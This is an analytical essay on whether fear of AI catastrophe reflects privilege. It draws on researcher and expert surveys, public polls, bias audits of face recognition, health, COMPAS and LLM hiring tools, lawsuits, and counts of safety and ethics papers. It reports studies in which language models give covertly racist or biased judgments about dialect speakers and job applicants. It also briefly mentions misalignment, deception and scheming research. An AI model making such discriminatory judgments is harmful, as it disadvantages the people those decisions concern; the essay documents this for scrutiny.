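Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts had written to about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, declined to take part because several questions asked him to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He said that the survey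 gave no mechanism for extinction and that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism.

Dietterich's refusal matters more than the funding because if researchers who find the questions absurd decline to take part, those who respond will be more worried than the profession as a whole. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that her team had tried to reduce such bias by contacting more people at more conferences. She also thinks it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about extinction. A low response rate leaves that question open, but the bias would have to be very strong for worried researchers to be only a negligible share of the field.

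Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had not sampled the conferences on AI and ethics, including FAccT. Of the objections to the survey, this one bears most directly on the composition claim. The critique is meant to explain why fairness researchers have different priorities, so leaving them out removes the most useful comparison group. It probably also raises the average level of worry about extinction, since most fairness researchers think uncontrollable AI is unlikely.

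In the 2016 survey, Asian respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, while North American respondents expected this in about 74. Expecting such machines is not the same as fearing them, but the result is some evidence against the view that superintelligence is a fantasy peculiar to Western men.

In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll of about a thousand AI experts in the United States, 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Pew asked about AI's effects in general, so the women may have been thinking of jobs or discrimination rather than extinction, but men, the more privileged group, were more optimistic.

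### What specialists in AI risk fear

Saeri and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison between discrimination and loss of control. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Its three rounds, held between September and November 2025, covered 24 kinds of risk.

The researchers recruited their panel through a database of specialists, recommendations from colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people they could count as invited, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey.

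The panel was no more representative of humanity than the effective altruists were. Of the 211 members whose region is known, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Saeri and colleagues do not report members' race or income or split the ratings by gender or region. A regional split would have been of little use anyway, because only two members were from Africa.

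The panel was more mixed in expertise and was not limited to the AI safety community. It included 100 people who claimed knowledge of unfair discrimination and 125 who claimed knowledge of misalignment. Nine worked at the companies building the most advanced models.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "systemic oppression at global scale". The threshold for this level is far short of extinction, and the level includes a kind of harm that most AI companies' own safety rules leave out, as Silva and Oduro complained.

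The five risks with the highest average severity were:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception and skill at designing weapons, whether people misuse them or the system itself goes wrong
- competition between developers or states
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power
- false information

Neither discrimination nor misalignment appears on the list or among the five risks that panel members named most often when asked to pick the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5 percent.

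These results partly hide fear of losing control, because the "dangerous capabilities" category includes harm from misaligned systems. The panel gave that category a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody adds new safeguards, and 12 percent if companies and governments take practical, affordable measures. With the same measures, the estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9 percent, while inequality and unemployment stood at 11 percent, as did concentration of power. The panel, which was two-thirds male and four-fifths Western, therefore considered catastrophic inequality slightly more likely than catastrophic misalignment if those measures were taken.

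I would not put much weight on a two-point gap, since different experts produced the two numbers. Only 66 members claimed expertise in inequality and employment, and people who specialise in a risk may think it worse than others would. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. These problems affect the size of the numbers, but it is less clear that they affect one risk much more than another.

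Discrimination was not in the panel's top five, but the panel still took it seriously, giving each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with the practical measures in place. Its members disagreed about what such a catastrophe would look like. One cited the use of AI against Uyghurs and Palestinians as severe harm that is already happening, and thought biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending would cost billions of dollars a year. Another, who does research on fairness, expected substantial or severe harm and put no points on catastrophe. Losses of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, so some experts may have been thinking of financial losses and others of apartheid.

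The panel also rated ordinary users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data as only minimally vulnerable to most. This resembles the insulation claim, but it divides people by their role in the industry, so a rich white man who uses a chatbot counts as vulnerable.

These results only partly fit the critique. Discrimination ranks below weapons and cyberattacks, as a critic would predict of such a panel, but the same critic would be surprised to find the concentration of power near the top of both lists. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein's complaint about who owns the software is close to a danger that specialists in AI risk already rank among the most serious.

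### The public and the white male effect

In YouGov's polls of 2023 and 2025, roughly two in five American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That is enough to refute the claim that worried Americans are mostly rich white men. White men are about three in ten American adults, so the richest third of them are about one in ten. Even if all of that third were worried, they would make up only a quarter of the worried. Telling a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned" is a weak form of worry, and few of these people will ever campaign about AI. But if the claim excludes them for that reason, it is about the movement's campaigners rather than the public.

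Older research on other hazards suggests that privileged members of the public may be less worried about superintelligence, not more. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, asked 1,512 Americans to rate hazards ranging from cigarettes to nuclear waste. White men gave lower risk ratings than white women or men and women of other races, a pattern that became known as the white male effect.

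Most of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks extremely low. They were more educated and more conservative than other people, had higher incomes, and trusted institutions and experts more. Flynn and colleagues suggested that such men see less danger in technology because they build, manage and profit from so much of it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people dismiss evidence of danger when it threatens activities their standing depends on.

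Both explanations treat privilege as a cause of complacency. A defender of the critique can reply that white men worry little about pesticides because pesticides don't threaten their position, whereas a superintelligence that outranked everybody would. This extends Whittaker's suggestion about Hinton to a whole class of people. Kahan and colleagues' theory might even support this reply, since they think people react to threats to their own standing.

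The most relevant poll I find is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). In 2018, 2,000 Americans were asked about machines that would do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person. Among those with household incomes above $100,000, 47 percent supported developing such machines, compared with 24 percent of those on less than $30,000. Support was also higher among men (39 percent) than women (25 percent). So the people with the most to lose from being outranked by such machines were the most supportive of building them. The poll is old, and someone can support a technology while fearing it, as the heads of several AI companies do. Still, the results look much more like the ordinary white male effect than an exception to it.

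It is therefore puzzling that white men in effective altruism worry about a technology that men like them tend to welcome. There are two possible explanations that don't require them to fear losing their rank. The first is politics, which may account for part of the difference. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of respondents were on the left and 4.5 percent on the right, whereas the white men behind the original effect were conservative. The second is that a movement people join to work on large, neglected problems will also attract those who are easily persuaded that such problems exist.

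Researchers could test the critique more directly by asking the same people about the risks of extinction and of biased decisions, then comparing the answers by race, gender and income. If the critique is right, affluent white men will rate the risk of extinction higher than other people do, and the risk of bias lower. If they rate both risks lower, privilege is a reason to be suspicious of people who say there is nothing to fear.

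## Audits, health data and court cases on who biased systems harm

The insulation claim is true only if biased algorithms do real harm and that harm falls mostly on people unlike the technology workers Nancy Jecker described. Fairness researchers have spent about a decade measuring the harm and who bears it. More recently, courts have begun to hear from people who say they lost a job or their freedom because of software.

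### How an audit works

An audit compares how a system treats two groups of people who deserve the same treatment. The auditor chooses the groups and a decision to study, then compares people who differ in group but in nothing else that should matter. In a paired test, the auditor invents these people, writing pairs of job applications that list the same education and work history under different names. Other audits use real past cases and records of what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient fell ill. The auditor then compares rates between the groups and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

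Which error rate to compare depends on the harm. For wrongful accusations, it is the false positive rate, the share of innocent people whom a system flags. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag claims as fraudulent, and investigators later establish who was honest. The software flagged 50 of the 1,000 honest claimants from the majority group and 60 of the 400 honest claimants from a minority, so the false positive rate was 5 percent for the majority and 15 percent for the minority. It wrongly flagged about as many people in each group, but an honest member of the minority was three times as likely to be flagged.

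Nobody learns how rejected job applicants would have done, so auditors of hiring software compare selection rates. If the software passes 120 of 400 men and 42 of 200 women on to an interview, the rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the women's rate is 0.7 of the men's. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would have to explain the gap. With six more women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the employer would pass. Because so few applicants can change the result, courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference.

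A paired test and a comparison of selection rates can give different results for the same software. The paired test shows whether the system reacts to the name. It can't detect a rule such as rejecting anyone with a two-year gap in employment, because both applicants in each pair have the same gap. Selection rates among real applicants would show that such a rule excludes mothers and people who have been seriously ill more often than others. US lawyers call the unequal effect of a neutral-looking rule disparate impact, and a plaintiff can sue over it without proving that anybody meant to discriminate.

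### Faces, patients and dialects

Silva and Oduro cite three well-known studies, on face analysis, health care and dialect, to show that AI systems harm Black people. The systems studied have since changed to different degrees.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The usual test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and sorted them by sex and skin type. Each product misclassified fewer than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women. This gap was not visible in the products' overall error rates, which were between 6 and 12 percent.

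When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies in the original audit had already cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, misclassified 31 and 22.5 percent of these women. Public audits seem to have improved mainly the products they named.

Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from searching a database for a matching face, as police software does. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that, for many of them, false matches were between ten and a hundred times as common in some groups as in others. The rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European faces. Some algorithms developed in China did well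 on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gap comes largely from the photographs developers train on. The best algorithms have become much more accurate since then, but even a low error rate produces false matches if police search millions of faces.

Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large US hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The hospital used a commercial algorithm to score patients' future needs, and automatically referred those in the top 3 percent to a programme of extra care. Among patients whose scores were at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8.

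The algorithm predicted cost quite accurately for both Black and white patients, but it used cost as a proxy for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. If the hospital had selected patients by illness, the Black share of those it put forward would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on 3.7 million of its own patient records. It and the researchers then tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84 percent. They tested this version on past records, and the result doesn't show what hospitals use today.

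All the patients had private insurance or Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The disadvantage therefore affected Black patients with good jobs, and poverty alone can't explain it.

Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues published *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* in 2024. They gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted 69 percent of speakers of African American English and 62 percent of speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 28 percent and 23 percent, respectively. When researchers asked openly about Black people,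 the newer models gave positive answers. Training on human feedback had apparently taught them to avoid saying racist things but had not removed their negative associations with the dialect.

The numbers measure an association in the models, not a harm that anyone has suffered, because no court sentences people this way. The models, up to GPT-4, are now several generations old. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), by Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and others, found that models also attach negative traits to people who write in German regional dialects, nearly all of whom would count as white in the United States. Naming the dialect explicitly made the bias worse in that study.

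### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS is a questionnaire-based tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Julia Angwin and three colleagues. They had obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. Below, "flagged" means COMPAS rated a defendant medium or high risk.

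| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the second row, which shows that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same whatever the defendant's race.

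Both sides were reading the same data correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why they could not both be satisfied. Call the share of a group that police rearrest *p*, the share of flagged people whom police rearrest PPV, and the share of rearrested people whom the tool missed FNR. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who were not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

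$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose 60 percent of the people a better tool flagged were rearrested (its PPV), and it missed 40 percent of those who were rearrested (its FNR), for both races. With Broward County's rearrest rates, it would still wrongly flag 42 percent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 26 percent of the white ones. Unless the groups have the same rearrest rate or the tool never wrongly flags anyone, the PPV, the FNR or the false positive rate must differ between them. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

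The proof doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because it takes the rearrest rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, bias accounts for part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent. But the proof does mean that calculation alone can't settle whether the tool is fair, because somebody has to decide which error matters more.

Many writers still give only ProPublica's side of the dispute. Karthikeyan and Boudourides do so in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), and add that the errors led to longer sentences, which ProPublica did not measure. They discuss the conflict between fairness measures elsewhere in the paper but do not connect it to COMPAS. Research since ProPublica's analysis has weakened the case for using COMPAS at all. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that its predictions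 were correct about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as those of volunteers recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. US courts have continued to use such scores, and Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider them as long as a score does not decide the sentence.

### Language models as recruiters

Amazon trained the best-known biased hiring tool on past applications, mostly from men, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges, as Karthikeyan and Boudourides recount. Amazon abandoned the tool, and it never became a product. Recruiters can now ask a general-purpose language model to read a CV, and researchers have tested dozens of these models.

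Nobody seems to know how many employers use automation or AI in hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an estimate by an association of personnel managers that about one in four organisations do. HireVue, which sells hiring software, puts the figure at seven in ten companies, and court filings put it at more than 80 percent of US employers. These figures probably cover tools ranging from keyword filters to chatbots.

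*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent audit, adapts a method that economists had used on human employers. In the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with distinctively white names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The callback rate for Black names was therefore two-thirds of the rate for white names, which fails the four-fifths rule. A later study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

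Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models for racial bias in hiring. For each of some 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they wrote four pairs of applicants, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Most pairs got the same answer for both applicants, so they give no information about bias. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, favoring the white applicant in 953 and the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percent of the total, slightly more than the gap in the later study of human employers.

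None of the thirteen newer models favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3 percentage points, although two of those results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most, by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable preference by race or gender.

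This finding complicates the claim that white men escape the harms of hiring software. Two other teams got partly similar results in 2025. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which looked neutral in simple tests favoured Black and female applicants once the prompt included realistic details about the company, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percent. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models score about 361,000 invented CVs and also found a preference for women, but the models scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men. An audit that reports race and gender separately can miss such a penalty.

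Gao and colleagues think that companies' efforts to make their models behave well after initial training first reversed the bias and later began to remove it. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after such training, and they used only one model to represent the "before" stage. They also write that bias depends on how an employer prompts the model, but their study can't show this because they used the same prompt throughout. It gave only the firm, job title, place and date, with no description of the work.

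*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of six models that anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Gao and colleagues had also tested related models, but this audit varied the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive, competitive wording lowered the models' scores for female candidates, and warmer, cooperative wording partly reversed this effect. Wording that hinted at who was unwelcome lowered the scores of non-white candidates far more. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way, the effect was about 0.3 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for non-white candidates. When models played job seekers, the non-white characters were also less likely to express interest.

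These models received an explicit label giving each candidate's race or gender, and a further test showed that the label was the main cause of the effect. Real applications seldom include one, so the large numbers probably overstate the bias in actual hiring. Still, closely related models can evidently be biased in either direction, depending on the job advertisement and on how the applicant's race or gender is indicated, so an employer can't infer much about its own system from an audit of someone else's.

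The gaps are also small by the four-fifths rule, the standard US regulators use. A difference of 2.12 points breaks the rule only if the model passes fewer than about 11 percent of white applicants. An applicant who sends out a hundred CVs might lose two interviews to GPT-3.5's bias toward white names, or gain up to three from the opposite bias in a newer model. The jobs were entry-level, so the white men at a disadvantage in this experiment are new graduates and clerks. Jecker had in mind leaders of technology companies, who are not hired through CV screening by chatbots.

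### Mobley v. Workday

Commercial hiring software has faced less independent testing than chatbots, but a lawsuit by Derek Mobley may now open it to scrutiny. Mobley has a finance degree from Morehouse College and worked in information technology until about 2017. He is Black, is over 40, and has a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that he began to suspect a machine was rejecting him when one rejection arrived in the middle of the night on a weekend. Most rejected applicants don't get even that clue, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people are affected.

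Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim that the company discriminated on purpose but in 2024 let the rest continue, accepting that a software company might be liable as an agent of the employers it serves. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join a claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On 22 June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint proceed. It includes the argument that the software penalises gaps in employment, which would hurt people who have been ill (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026). The applicants did not ask for class status until September, with separate groups for race, sex, age and disability, although ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* presented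 the June ruling as the go-ahead for a class action.

Workday filed its answer on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two briefs. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three tools, which compare a CV with the advertisement, rate how well an application fits, and search for suitable past applicants. Two companies built them, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that the applicants' own expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

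The applicants' accounts cannot settle whether Workday's tools made a difference. They describe the same result, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and at nearly 500 that had not, and Workday takes this as a sign that the tools had no effect. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would consist of rejections at both kinds of employer even if the tools were badly biased. Only the selection rates of all applicants, including the successful ones, could settle the question.

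Its point about age is much stronger. The records that Workday handed over don't contain applicants' ages, so the expert did not analyse age. So far, no statistical comparison between older and younger applicants supports the claims of the largest group in the best-known case on algorithmic hiring.

Workday also says that its technology considers only qualifications and never race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the company could still be liable, because the applicants are arguing disparate impact, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains. For the same reason, the audit by Gao and colleagues is not evidence in Workday's favour. They compared applicants with identical histories, whereas Mobley's complaint is partly about histories that differ. They also tested other software. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the age group, its members could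 still sue individually, though few people can afford to fight a software company over a job they didn't get.

### Arrests after a face match

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a security camera image through face recognition software, which returned a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the images in the court file show that Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair but had little else in common. Police arrested Osorio in Florida the following January, sent him to Kentucky, and held him until he got bail about two weeks later. He had been at work in Nebraska when the man walked into the bank, and prosecutors dropped the case in May 2025.

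Osorio sued, and in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no jury has heard the evidence. Kilmer's department already had a policy of treating a face recognition match as a lead to investigate, not as an identification.

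Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, spent far longer in jail. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used false papers to steal from banks, and Clearview AI's software returned Lipps as a match. Officers arrested her in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. She says she had never been to North Dakota. By the time she got out, she had lost her home, car and belongings, according to her complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and decided it was not enough to charge anyone.

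Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre on police practice, knows of at least 16 such wrongful arrests in the United States (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). Biometric Update writes that the people misidentified have been primarily Black, but neither outlet gives a breakdown. The true number is certainly higher, because police sometimes deliberately keep their use of the software out of their notes, according to a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. Calculating a false positive rate for each race would also require knowing how many innocent people of each race police have searched for or against, and nobody publishes that.

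Two causes could produce the pattern, and they require different remedies. The software may confuse Black faces more often, as the 2019 federal tests found. Or police may search mugshot collections, in which Black people are overrepresented because police have arrested them disproportionately. Even an algorithm that was equally accurate for every race would produce more false matches among people whose photographs are in the collection. Someone who has never had a mugshot taken is safe from such a search, which is a clear case of insulation. Having no mugshot offers less protection against Clearview, which gathered its photographs from the open internet, where affluent professionals also post pictures of themselves.

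### Who is insulated, and from what

The insulation claim is about affluent white men, but most audits record only race and sex, and hardly any record income. Several of the clearest cases of harm by class come from welfare offices, where the question of race may not arise. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people through its "Robodebt" system, which compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages calculated from tax records. The system used crude arithmetic rather than AI, and it harmed only people who had needed welfare. In the Netherlands, the harm depended on nationality as well as class. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a risk model that treated foreign citizenship as a warning sign, and the government resigned over the affair in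 2021.

Bias tied to country or language can harm people who are quite well off. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of these essays as machine-written, but they made almost no such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Some students who take such tests have parents who can pay for an American degree, and many leading AI researchers once took one.

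Racial and gender bias also affect people higher up the income scale. The health algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients who had insurance, Mobley has a finance degree, and the women whom Amazon's tool marked down were applying for well-paid technical jobs. The critique contrasts affluent white men with "people who already face bias", and it correctly places these people in the second group. They are counterexamples only if the critique is shortened to "the rich are safe".

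For affluent white men, the evidence mostly supports the claim. In the studies of faces, patients and defendants, white people or men had the lower rate of harmful errors. Hiring is the exception, but the recent bias against white and male names is small and concerns jobs that affluent people no longer seek. Money also helps after a mistake. Lipps's lawsuit describes a $100,000 bond and the loss of her home during her months in jail, and a surgeon in the same position would probably have kept the house.

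Age bias is harder to fit into the privilege argument, because it can also harm affluent white men. The 15,000 applicants in the Workday case allege, but have not yet proved, that software is screening out experienced professionals. If they are right, some of those professionals must be white men who have earned good salaries. People who worry about superintelligence may not think much about this risk, though, since US law against age discrimination protects people from 40 onwards and the average effective altruist is well under 40.

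The claim is less accurate about the wider group whose fear it is supposed to explain. Many effective altruists are not white men, and the American adults who told pollsters they were concerned about extinction must include many people who receive benefits, have dark skin, or are over 40 and looking for work. Insulation from the harms of biased systems can't be the reason these people are afraid.

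## Counts of research papers on safety, ethics and race

Published papers offer a rough check on the omission claim, that people who worry about superintelligence ignore present discrimination. A researcher who spends months on a danger will usually name it in the paper's abstract. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro counted the subjects of such papers. Based on their reading of Sylvia Wynter, they expected racial harm to be missing from safety research, and they stated in advance which results would prove them wrong. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) instead counted collaborations, to see whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together.

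### How a language model sorted 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the title and abstract of nearly every main-track paper that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven conferences on machine learning and language processing accounted for 97.5 percent of the papers. The other three, including FAccT, focus on ethics and society.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the abstracts in two stages. A keyword search would have been simpler, but it could have counted irrelevant papers, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" is also a statistical term.

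In the first stage, the model sorted papers into four classes by their main focus. *AI ethics* meant research on harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. *AI safety* meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The third class covered the reliability of narrower systems, and everything else went into general machine learning. Unclear papers were to go into ethics or safety, because the next stage could remove papers but not recover them. This stage kept 8,374 papers, or 12.1 percent.

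In the second stage, Silva and Oduro ran those papers through a newer version of the model with a prompt of about 4,100 words. The model rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, from 1 (a side note) to 3 (the main goal), and they dropped every paper rated 1. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. For each, the model recorded the methods, the kind of evidence, any mention of harm to people, and whether the abstract described that harm in the vocabulary of safety or of ethics. It had to quote the supporting phrase before classifying how a paper treated race.

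To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a second model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed on 98 percent of the decisions to keep or drop a paper. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other, so Silva and Oduro also report Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 for whether it mentions harm to people. The weakest step was the decision to drop side notes, with a kappa of only 0.46.

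One of the two authors then judged the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with DeepSeek on 96 of them, including 30 of the 35 about race. DeepSeek's four mistakes about naming Black communities were all papers it had missed, so its count is probably a little low. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and two language models can easily make the same mistakes.

### Safety overtakes ethics

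The ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 0.5 percent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, when safety papers overtook them by 69.

Silva and Oduro say the ethics share stayed between 5 and 7 percent, but by their own totals it was 4.6 percent in 2020 and 6.0 percent in 2025. Ethics research therefore grew somewhat faster than the conferences did, even as safety research expanded. At the seven mainstream conferences, though, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,255 to 836 by 2025.

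The measured growth of safety research depends on how safety is defined. Few systems in 2020 were "highly capable" under the definition, so few papers could have been about them. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability, and for roughly the same years they found almost equal numbers of papers purely on safety (2,874) and purely on ethics (2,959). Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on papers that appear in both studies. Their model gave the same label to 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, but to only 27 percent of those labeled safety. It classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Researchers seem to agree fairly well on what counts as ethics research, but much less on what counts as safety research.

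Most of the 2,182 safety papers are not about catastrophe either. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72 percent. Another 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, cover control of uncooperative systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, a share that surprised Silva and Oduro. The figure is probably too low, because the table it comes from gives each paper a single main topic. A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to grow a virus might be listed under red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears.

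Even so, the 28 papers make it hard to use the count against people who fear superintelligence. An engineer can work on making chatbots harder to abuse without having any view on extinction, and the sample may consist largely of such engineers.

### Race in the abstracts

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method for looking inside image generators, which its inventors also applied to bias, and the other is an essay that uses Indigenous theories of knowledge to discuss the control of advanced AI. None of the safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities.

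Such a count is hard to interpret without a comparison, because most papers on any technical subject don't mention race. Among the 4,226 ethics papers, 442 (10.5 percent) mention race and 77 (1.8 percent) name Black communities. If safety papers had named Black communities at the same rate, there would be about 40 such papers, so the absence of any is not due to a small sample. But only 6 percent of ethics papers treat race as a substantial or central topic, a share that has hardly changed since 2020. With the two safety papers, that makes 254 papers focused on race, of which 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities" without saying which.

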